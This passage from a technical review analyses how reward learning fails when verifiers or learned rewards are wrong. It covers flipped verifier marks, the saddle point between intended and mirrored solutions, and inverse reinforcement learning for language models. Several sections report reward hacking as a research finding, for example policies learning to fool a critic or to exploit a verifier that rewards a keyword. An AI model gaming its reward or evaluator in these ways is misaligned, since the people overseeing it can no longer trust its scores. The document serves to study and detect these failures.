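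Tangkaratt and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking robots. It outperformed the alternatives when the nominal share of non-expert data was 20, 30 or 40 per cent, and did about as well as the best of them at 0 and 10 per cent. The true share never exceeded 43 per cent, so the experiments confirm that the method works when a minority of the data is non-expert, but don't show how it performs when most of the data is.

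When a question has many possible answers, mostly wrong labels do not necessarily reverse the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic marking used to train language models. In one study, a model answered each maths question several times and took its most common answer as correct. At first, only 37 per cent of these labels were right, but 92 per cent of the rewards were, because a wrong answer seldom matched a wrong label and so correctly earned no reward. This protection can disappear as the model's answers converge. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 training steps, while the reward the model gave itself kept rising.

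### Verifiers that mark answers wrongly

Language-model training offers a direct test of a reversed reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program called a verifier marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the answers with above-average marks more likely. A verifier is a reward decoder that outputs only 0 or 1. Its average output for correct answers is the true-positive rate and its average output for wrong ones is the false-positive rate, so the decoder gap is

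Δψ = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

Statisticians call this difference Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how it affects training. Subtracting the group's average mark leaves the difference between correct and wrong answers unchanged at Δψ. The method then divides by the standard deviation of the marks, s. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes at a rate proportional to

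−(Δψ/s)·p²(1 − p)².

Wrong answers disappear if the gap is positive and replace correct ones if it is negative. If the gap is zero, there is no systematic change. A penalty for moving away from the original model keeps p from reaching 0 or 1, but if the gap is negative, the model still ends up worse than it started.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's marks at random. Before training, the model solved about 13 per cent of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table gives its success rate after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

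| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Decoder gap | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16 |

A gap of −0.1 was enough to destroy almost all of the model's ability. But this is the only negative value in the table, and the software may have made the collapse worse. It gave zero to answers over the length limit, and a failing model may write longer answers, which would push the gap down further. Training also ended too early to test the prediction that every positive gap eventually leads to the same accuracy.

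The formula may explain why the two verifiers with a gap of 0.3 did not do equally well. For a problem that the model gets wrong 87 per cent of the time, s is 0.19 when the verifier's only errors are rejecting correct answers and 0.44 when its only errors are accepting wrong ones. Learning should therefore start more than twice as fast in the first case.

Real verifiers usually have a positive gap. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, a gap of about 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of about 0.50. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with real but incomplete software tests, which also have a positive gap. As the theory predicts, wrong programs did not become more common in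 any of three model families. But close to half of the wrongly rewarded programs had a real bug, and these were concentrated in particular tasks.

The closest thing to a naturally reversed reward in Gupta and Joshi's survey is a study that negated the written criteria a judge used to score answers. This reduced the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some criteria reduced it much less.

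The average gap is a poor guide when the model can influence the verifier's errors. Suppose a verifier's only mistake is to accept wrong answers that contain a certain word, and one wrong answer in a hundred contains it. The gap is then 0.99. Training rewards the word, and once every wrong answer contains it, the gap is zero. The theory, like the 2021 analysis by Xie and colleagues, assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, but this verifier's errors also depend on the word. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a false reward for the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent.

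The theory also fails to predict some results with purely random errors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent of the marks were flipped, although the gap was still 0.4. A Qwen maths model improved by 21.4 points on a standard test with random rewards, which make the gap zero, though other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test problems before, or the training method may have amplified the model's existing habits.

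### Which anchor to use

If there is only one sign to determine, a little outside information is enough. Suppose each trusted label is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three labels then gives the right sign 97 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 99 per cent. But a person may plan well in one kind of task and badly in another, and a decoder may need a separate sign for each action. Each kind of task or action then needs its own outside information.

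| Anchor | What the learner has to be given | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Known tasks | Demonstrations in tasks whose reward is known | The demonstrator has different biases in the new tasks |
| Near-optimality | An assurance that the demonstrator usually does well | Her errors are systematic |
| Known failures | Examples that are known to be bad | The failures were nearly successes |
| Rankings | Which of two demonstrations is better | The person ranking them shares the demonstrator's errors |
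| Trusted labels | Correct verdicts on some examples | The policy moves on to cases that the labels don't cover |

Demonstrations on tasks with a known reward give the most information, since they show what kind of mistakes a demonstrator makes as well as the sign of the reward. But this approach needs a lot of such data. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, seven eighths of the demonstrations came with a known reward. Assuming that demonstrators are near-optimal required no such data and worked almost as well, but most of the simulated demonstrators were close to optimal.

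Known failures serve the same purpose as a baseline policy that does badly. They are most useful when they differ from success in many ways. A robot that carries a cup across a room and drops it at the last moment did almost everything right, so a learner that treats the whole attempt as bad may assign a low reward to carrying cups.

A ranking of demonstrations rules out either a reward or its negation, because the demonstration with the higher total under one has the lower total under the other. Tangkaratt and colleagues describe earlier methods that need such rankings, and others that need some demonstrations scored by the probability that an expert produced them. The rankings and scores both depend on the judgement of whoever supplies them. If the demonstrator ranks her own attempts and her β is also negative when she ranks, the rankings will match the wrong reward.

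Trusted labels can be expensive, so researchers try to use few of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a fast rule-based checker and has a small language model review answers that the checker rejected. The method uses these reviews to estimate how often the checker rejects correct answers, and corrects its training updates accordingly. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurately the language model reviews the answers.

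The placement of labels matters as much as their number. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a model trained on its own majority answers. Correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. With a verifier that the model could exploit, using a trusted verifier at every tenth step only turned a lasting plateau into a delay. The researchers had to use the trusted verifier at every second step to prevent a complete collapse, and even then the model kept producing the answers that fooled the exploitable one.

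## Whether joint training reaches the intended optimum

An anchor can make the intended solution the best one, and enough data can make it score highest in the sample, but training may still not reach it. When a policy and a reward decoder both start untrained, small chance differences in their starting values can make them converge to the mirrored solution, even if it scores only a ninth as much as the intended one. Learning from demonstrations avoids this failure in theory, but experiments with language models show other ways joint training can fail.

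### A saddle between the two solutions

The following model is ours. In interaction-grounded learning the joint objective is the product u·d, where u = V(π) − V(π_bad) is the policy's advantage over the baseline and d = Δψ is the decoder gap. Suppose training adjusts u and d directly by gradient ascent, which moves each number uphill at a speed equal to the slope of the score. The slope is d in the direction of u, and u in the direction of d, so

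u′ = d  and  d′ = u,

where the prime marks a rate of change. A decoder that points the right way improves the policy, and a reversed decoder makes it worse. In the same way, a policy that beats the baseline improves the decoder, and one that falls short of it pushes the decoder towards reversal. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

(u + d)′ = u + d  and  (u − d)′ = −(u − d).

The sum u + d grows exponentially and keeps its sign, while the difference between u and d shrinks towards zero. Both u and d therefore end up with the initial sign of u + d.

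The origin is the point where the policy only matches the baseline and the decoder's output carries no information about the reward. It is a saddle point, where the slope is zero and the score rises in some directions and falls in others. One uphill route leads to the intended solution and the other to the mirrored one.

In the earlier problem with ten actions, a random baseline and clear feedback, the intended solution scores 0.9 and the mirrored one 0.1. The value of u can lie between −0.1 and 0.9, and d between −1 and 1. If training starts at u = −0.02 and d = 0.01, which sum to −0.01, the decoder points slightly the right way but the policy is slightly worse than random. Because u is negative, d falls to zero while u is still about −0.017, and from then on both fall together. Training stops at u = −0.1 and d = −1, with a policy that is never right. The score rises throughout, from −0.0002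 to 0.1. A start at u = −0.01 and d = 0.02 would have led to a policy that is always right.

The heights of the two peaks do not affect this outcome, because gradient ascent follows only the local slope and does not compare the peaks.

Most runs start close to the saddle because an untrained policy chooses almost at random and an untrained decoder has a gap near zero. If the starting points are spread evenly around the origin, half the runs end at the mirrored solution.

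The relative speed of the two learners also matters. If the policy's learning rate is a and the decoder's is b, the deciding quantity becomes

√b·u + √a·d,

so the slower learner's starting value has more influence. From u = −0.02 and d = 0.01, training reaches the intended solution if the policy learns more than four times as fast as the decoder, because the policy then catches up with the decoder before the decoder has turned.

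Training the decoder first on the same product would not help here. With the policy held at u = −0.02, the slope for the gap is −0.02, so this warm-up would turn the small positive gap negative. A warm-up can set the right direction only if it uses information from outside the product, such as labelled examples or demonstrations.

Real training changes the weights of a model instead of moving u and d directly. If the policy and the decoder have separate weights, the equations become

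u′ = d·|∇u|²  and  d′ = u·|∇d|²,

where |∇u|² and |∇d|² measure how strongly u and d respond to changes in their own weights. These factors are never negative, so one conclusion carries over: once u and d are both negative, neither can rise again. But the factors vary during training, which bends the line that separates the two outcomes, and a run can stall where one of them is close to zero. The model also ignores sampling noise, which can carry a run across the line near the origin, and it assumes that the feedback depends only on the reward. It explains how training can reverse the reward but can't predict how often it will.

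### Restarts and a corrected decoder

Xie and colleagues encountered both the reversal and the stalling when they implemented their algorithm, E2G. Their policy used the softmax function to turn scores into action probabilities, and gradient training of such policies is known to depend heavily on the starting weights.

The first remedy is an adaptive restart, in which the learner starts again with new weights if its estimated joint score stays below a threshold early in training. The learner can't observe its true success rate, but it can estimate the joint score from its random exploration rounds. A suitable threshold is near V(π_bad), which was 0.1 in the experiments, because no mirrored pair has a true score above that value.

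The estimated score also shows how well the policy is doing once the decoder points the right way. If ε bounds the estimation error, Xie and colleagues show that

V(π) ≥ V(π_bad) + (estimated score − ε)/Δψ\*.

If the baseline is 0.1, a perfect decoder is available, the estimate is 0.7 and the error is at most 0.1, the policy must be right at least 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also applied the restart rule to the ordinary bandit learner that observed the reward, because bad starting weights could hold that learner back too.

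Reliable restarts need a lot of data, because sampling error can lift a mirrored pair's estimate above the threshold. The researchers found that the amount was usually too large for a learner that has to act while it learns, so they added a second remedy that checks the decoder directly. The learner counts the share of exploration rounds in which the decoder's output is above one half. Random actions should mostly fail, so if this share exceeds 50 per cent, the learner replaces ψ with 1 − ψ. For their linear decoders, this means changing the sign of every weight. The check relies on data from random actions, so the learner would have to reweight the rounds first if another policy had collected them.

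In our model, restarts are still needed even with the correction. Suppose the correction works perfectly, so that the gap is never negative, and training starts at u = −0.02 with a corrected gap of 0.01. The policy is still worse than the baseline, so the learner can raise its score by shrinking the gap. The gap reaches zero when u is about −0.017, and the policy and the decoder both stop learning. The decoder is no longer reversed, but it is useless. The score is then zero, well below the threshold, so the restart rule triggers a restart.

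Restarts were cheap in these experiments. One trial took less than 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card.

### Why demonstrations remove the second peak

In the product u·d, both parts climb the same hill, but with demonstrations the policy and the reward model pull in opposite directions.

A two-arm example of ours shows the difference. An expert picks the left arm 80 per cent of the time. Let w be the reward that the learner assigns to the left arm minus the reward it assigns to the right, and let q be the learner's own probability of picking left. Reward learning changes w at the rate

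w′ = 0.8 − q.

If the policy is always the best one for the current reward, with an entropy weight λ of 1, then q = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). A fully reversed start, w = −1.39, gives q = 0.2, so w initially rises at a rate of 0.6. It keeps rising until it reaches its only stationary point, w = 1.39, where q = 0.8.

This relies on the policy keeping up with the reward. Solving for the best policy after every change to the reward is slow. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single-loop algorithm that avoids this. The reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of m units, and a second network of the same kind estimates Q, the long-run value of each action. Each iteration of the algorithm has four steps.

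1. The learner observes one transition under its current policy and makes one small correction to Q.
2. It updates the policy, giving each action a probability proportional to e^Q.
3. It draws one recorded trajectory of the expert's and generates one of its own.
4. It changes the reward weights slightly, to raise the reward along the expert's trajectory and lower it along its own.

The method uses two timescales, with the policy meant to adapt quickly and the reward slowly, so that the policy stays close to the best one for the current reward. After K iterations, the average squared slope of the likelihood is at most on the order of K^(−1/8), plus an error that shrinks as the networks widen. The first term shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 256 times as many iterations.

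The paper corrects Q with a step of order K^(−3/4) and updates the reward with a step of order K^(−σ). It recommends σ = −1/8, which is outside the theorem's own range of 0 to 1. The bound gives the stated rate for any σ from 1/8 to 7/8, but the reward's step is the smaller of the two in long runs only if σ is above 3/4.

A slope of zero shows only that training has stopped, and a neural network could have stopped at a poor local optimum. The argument that it hasn't requires a very wide network. When such a network learns, each unit's weights need to move only a little, so nearly all units that were active for a given input stay active, and the network's output is almost a linear function of its weights. For any fixed policy, the objective is the expert's expected reward minus the policy's, along with an entropy term that doesn't involve the reward, so it is also almost linear in the reward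 weights. The likelihood is the minimum of this objective over all policies, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, so it has no separate peaks. Any point where the slope is zero is therefore a global optimum, up to an error of order 1/√m, where m is the network's width.

### A global optimum that need not be unique

Concavity rules out local maxima below the global maximum, but more than one reward can reach it. In the earlier two-room example, the button, room and toll rewards all maximise the likelihood, as does every mixture of them.

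Zhang and colleagues claim that the optimal reward is unique, based on concavity and a regularity assumption that limits how much the value of a state can change when the estimates of Q change. The assumption ensures that each reward leads to exactly one Q, and hence to one policy. Uniqueness of the reward would require the converse, that each policy comes from only one reward, and the assumption does not ensure this.

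Their final result also assumes that the true reward is already known for "an action", without making clear whether this means one action in one state or one action in every state. In the two rooms, all three rewards assign −1.61 to staying in A, so knowing that value would not distinguish them. Knowing the reward for staying in each room would, as in the economists' approach. Even then, the result bounds only the learned reward's shortfall in likelihood, not its distance from the true reward.

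The amount of data it asks for is implausible as well. The required number of demonstrations is

2·ln(2/δ)/(ε²m²(1 − γ)²),

which falls as the network gets wider. With 1,000 units, a discount factor of 0.9, an error ε of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 0.07 demonstrations. A learner can't recover an expert's preferences from less than one demonstration, so the formula gives no practical guidance.

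In the paper's experiments, simulated robots used a single expert trajectory to learn to move. The table gives the average true reward over three random starts.

| Robot | Direct copying of actions | Single-loop method | Expert | Single-loop method as a share of expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 21 | 3,263 | 3,593 | 91 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 5,075 | 5,098 | 100 |
| Walker | −14 | 5,182 | 5,344 | 97 |
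| Ant | 760 | 4,920 | 5,926 | 83 |

These are strong results for the policy, though a competing method did better on Hopper. They don't test the theorem closely. The networks had two layers of 64 units, far from the infinite-width limit, and the policy trained for ten episodes between reward updates instead of making one correction. The reported scores also measure how well the robots moved, not whether the learned reward matched the true one. The comparison excludes adversarial inverse reinforcement learning because it performed poorly even after extensive tuning.

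### What anchors the reward in language models

Many tasks have no verifier to check a language model's answers but do have expert answers to learn from, so researchers have used these to train a policy and a reward model together. The policy is the language model that writes answers, and the reward model, usually a second copy of it, judges them. Because the researchers know which answers came from the expert, they can train the reward model to identify those answers, but it can do this using features that have little to do with good reasoning.

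Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that labelling every expert text good and every policy text bad does not constrain the reward model enough, because it can learn to recognise the expert's style. Their method, R-AIRL, therefore includes both styles among the good examples and among the bad ones. The good examples are the expert's original texts and any policy text that reaches the same final answer. The bad examples are policy texts that reach a different answer and expert texts into which the researchers have inserted errors, for instance by swapping numbers or changing a plus to a minus.

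They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

| Training examples for the reward model | Problems solved at first attempt (%) | Correct answer ranked above incorrect one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert text good, policy text bad | 31 | 62 |
| Final answers compared with the expert's | 56 | 77 |
| Final answers compared, with all three kinds of inserted error | 56 | 85 |

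The last column, like the sign of the decoder gap, indicates the direction of the reward. A figure of 50 per cent means the reward carries no information, and a lower figure means it is reversed. The weakest anchor still gave the right direction, but not much more. In the last two rows, inserting errors made the reward better at separating right from wrong without improving the policy, so accuracy is a poor measure of the reward.

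R-AIRL first trains only the reward model, for a warm-up of 250 steps. The policy then trains for 400 steps, with three reward updates for each policy update. Under the saddle model, this kind of warm-up is useful because the expert's answers supply a direction before the policy starts to move. The ablations vary the inserted errors, the limits on the reward and the number of answers per question, but not the warm-up, so they don't show how much it contributes.

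*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method that trains one language model as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's, then either chooses which one the expert wrote or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice, and the policy receives 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. In the mathematics tasks, a tie gave the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6.

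The record of which answer came from the expert anchors joint training. On problems with a single correct result, this record is almost as useful as a verifier, because a policy answer that differs from the expert's is nearly always wrong. In poetry, a difference from the expert's answer is not evidence that the policy's answer is worse, because two good poems on the same theme can have nothing in common.

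Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, train a reward model that scores each small piece of text, known as a token. It learns to give the expert's solutions higher scores than the policy's. The objective formally calls for samples from the best policy under the current reward. The current policy isn't that policy, so the method gives each sampled solution τ a weight of

exp(r(τ))/π(τ),

where r(τ) is its learned reward and π(τ) the probability that the policy would write it. Solutions that the policy writes too rarely thus count for more. In long texts these weights can become very uneven. If two solutions have equal rewards and log-probabilities of −100 and −110, the second gets about 22,000 times the weight of the first, so a single sample can dominate an update.

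Wu and colleagues' algorithm takes an outcome reward as well as expert solutions as input, and it computes these weights for solutions that the outcome reward marks as failures, although they present the method as learning from expert solutions alone. The direction of the learned reward therefore depends on both the expert's solutions and the marks. This design is sensible where a verifier exists, but its success can't show that demonstrations alone would have been enough.

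### Rising rewards, ties and cycles

Joint training can fail even when the reward has the right overall direction. Fanconi and colleagues observed this with Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The learned reward could keep rising without lasting improvement in accuracy on separate questions, because the policy had learned to produce answers that the reward model scored higher but that were no more accurate.

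The usual sign of progress in adversarial training, a fall in the reward model's accuracy towards 50 per cent, is just as ambiguous. Accuracy should fall as the policy approaches the expert and the two become harder to tell apart, but it also falls if the policy has found a way to fool the reward model. Fanconi and colleagues therefore treat the fall as progress only if the policy's own accuracy rises too.

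Joint training did worse when the reward model scored every token. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8 per cent of problems after training with one score at the end of each text, 78.8 per cent with a score every 15 tokens, and 38.4 per cent with a score for every token. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce expert text, it solved 70.1 per cent. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model's errors on individual tokens, which add up to a noisy signal.

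A reward can also stop varying. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's written reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time. A critic that picks the expert's answer with probability p receives an average reward of p, while a tie always receives 0.55, so a tie is the better choice once p drops below 0.55. The policy then receives 0.6 for every answer and learns nothing, because training relies on differences in reward between answers to the same question. In normal training, the critic still settled on ties about 70 per cent of the time, but the remaining decisions were enough for the policy to learn from.

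Cycling is another failure. The two-arm example shows how it can arise. Suppose that the policy follows the reward step by step and has no entropy bonus, so that

w′ = 0.8 − q  and  q′ = w.

When the policy's probability q of picking the left arm is below 0.8, the reward w for that arm grows. The reward is still positive when q reaches 0.8, so q overshoots. The reward then falls, q drops back below 0.8, and the cycle repeats. As a result, w and q circle the point w = 0, q = 0.8 without reaching it. An entropy bonus with weight λ damps this motion. If the policy and the reward model learn equally fast, the swings near the resting point disappear when λ is above about 0.32.

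Cai and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. In their full method, half of the critic's training data consists of comparisons stored from earlier in the run. Without these, the policy cycled through a set of tricks that fooled the critic, which kept forgetting the earlier ones. After about 300 steps the critic's reward swung violently, and eventually the critic output only ties. Accuracy on DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, was 35.4 per cent without the stored comparisons, compared with 41.3 per cent for the full method and 35.7 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. On poetry the rewards oscillated even with the full method, though quality improved overall.

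### Good policies are not proof of a good reward

The policies themselves often did well. R-AIRL with a single score per text beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task, although the lead was small outside GSM8K. The two exceptions were Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro and on medical questions. Cai and colleagues report the following results for RARO. The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the third gives how often GPT-5, as judge, preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

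| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Best method without a verifier, other than RARO | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach 24 with four numbers), 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none exists |

None of these figures measures the learned reward, which can be uninformative even when the policy matches the expert. In the two-arm example without an entropy bonus, the resting point has q = 0.8, which copies the expert perfectly, and w = 0, which gives both arms the same reward. Someone who evaluated only the policy would conclude that the learner had succeeded completely.

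Some of the experiments do examine the reward. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from each trained policy and used the learned reward to choose one. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The most informative case is one where training had failed. With a score for every token, Qwen2.5-7B solved 38.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems, but choosing among its answers by reward raised this to 55.7 per cent. So the reward still tended to favour correct answers, and the failure came from using it to train the policy.

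The reward models also worked on text from a policy they had not trained with. They improved the choice among answers from a separately fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in all 18 combinations of reward model and task, by 1.9 to 13 points. In another test, the researchers planted a single error in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. For the best reward model, this drop was close to the error in 86.1 per cent of cases, compared with about 56 per cent by chance.

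RARO's critic passed a similar test, a knockout tournament in which it compared the policy's answers with each other. With 16 answers per question, the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. But Cai and colleagues, who ran the test, observe that the critic may rank very different answers highest at different points in training, so it is hard to tell which reward the method has recovered.

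Wu and colleagues tested rePIRL with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, and report that it outperformed earlier methods for learning step-by-step rewards. They also used the trained reward model to select answers and to train models at test time, where they say it matched methods with a verifiable outcome reward. Training a model on a finished reward model tests the reward more directly than measuring the performance of the policy learned alongside it.

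These tests all measure usefulness on particular tasks. A reward that ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones may still fail to capture other things the experts cared about, such as brevity or clarity, and the experiments have no true reward to compare it with.

### Checks on a jointly learned reward

The easiest check is to test the learned reward on labelled cases not used in training. The researcher takes pairs of one good and one bad outcome and counts how often the reward ranks the good one higher. If it does so 85 per cent of the time, the two-arm formula given earlier requires 13 independent pairs for 95 per cent confidence that the reward tends to rank good outcomes above bad ones. At 62 per cent, the figure for R-AIRL's weakest anchor, the formula requires about 104. The pairs should include recent outputs of the policy, since the policy may have learned to exploit the reward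 in those cases.

These studies used labels to choose which version of the model to keep, even though the phrase "from demonstrations alone" suggests otherwise. Fanconi and colleagues tested each run every 100 steps and kept the version with the most correct answers on validation questions. Cai and colleagues also kept the version that performed best in validation, using a verifier for mathematics. This protects the reported results from a late collapse, but a user without labels couldn't make the same choice and might keep a version from after the collapse. The cases used to choose the final version also can't provide an independent test of it.

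Training from several random starts can reveal the trap that the saddle model describes. If each start has an even chance of ending at the mirrored solution, the probability that five independent starts all end there is 1 in 32. The learner then keeps the run with the highest joint score, which works only if the objective scores the intended solution higher than the mirrored one. Under the per-action objective, restarts produce both solutions, but their scores tie, so there is no reason to prefer either. The starts must also be independent, because runs that share a pretrained model and a warm-up may all end at the same wrong solution.

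The language-model studies provide little evidence about how much results vary between training runs. Fanconi and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both calculate their margins of error by resampling the test questions, which measures only how much the results depend on the choice of questions. Repeating the runs would take a lot of computing power. RARO used 16 high-end graphics processors for its smaller models and 32 for the largest.

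The most demanding check is to freeze the learned reward and train a fresh policy on it. In joint training, the reward model changes whenever the policy exploits a weakness, so the pair can do well together even if no single version of the reward would have been enough. A fresh policy has only the final version to learn from. In the two-arm example without an entropy bonus, a fresh policy would learn nothing because the reward difference is zero. The reward inferred with Shah and colleagues' unanchored planner would also fail this check.

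The fresh policy should train long enough to exploit any errors in the reward, while the researcher tracks the policy's accuracy on labelled cases. If accuracy falls from the start, the reward is probably reversed. If accuracy rises and then falls while the policy's score under the learned reward keeps rising, the reward has the right direction but contains errors that the policy can exploit. If the reward is meant for use in other environments, the fresh policy also has to train in a changed environment, because a mistake like learning the button reward instead of the room reward would show up only there.
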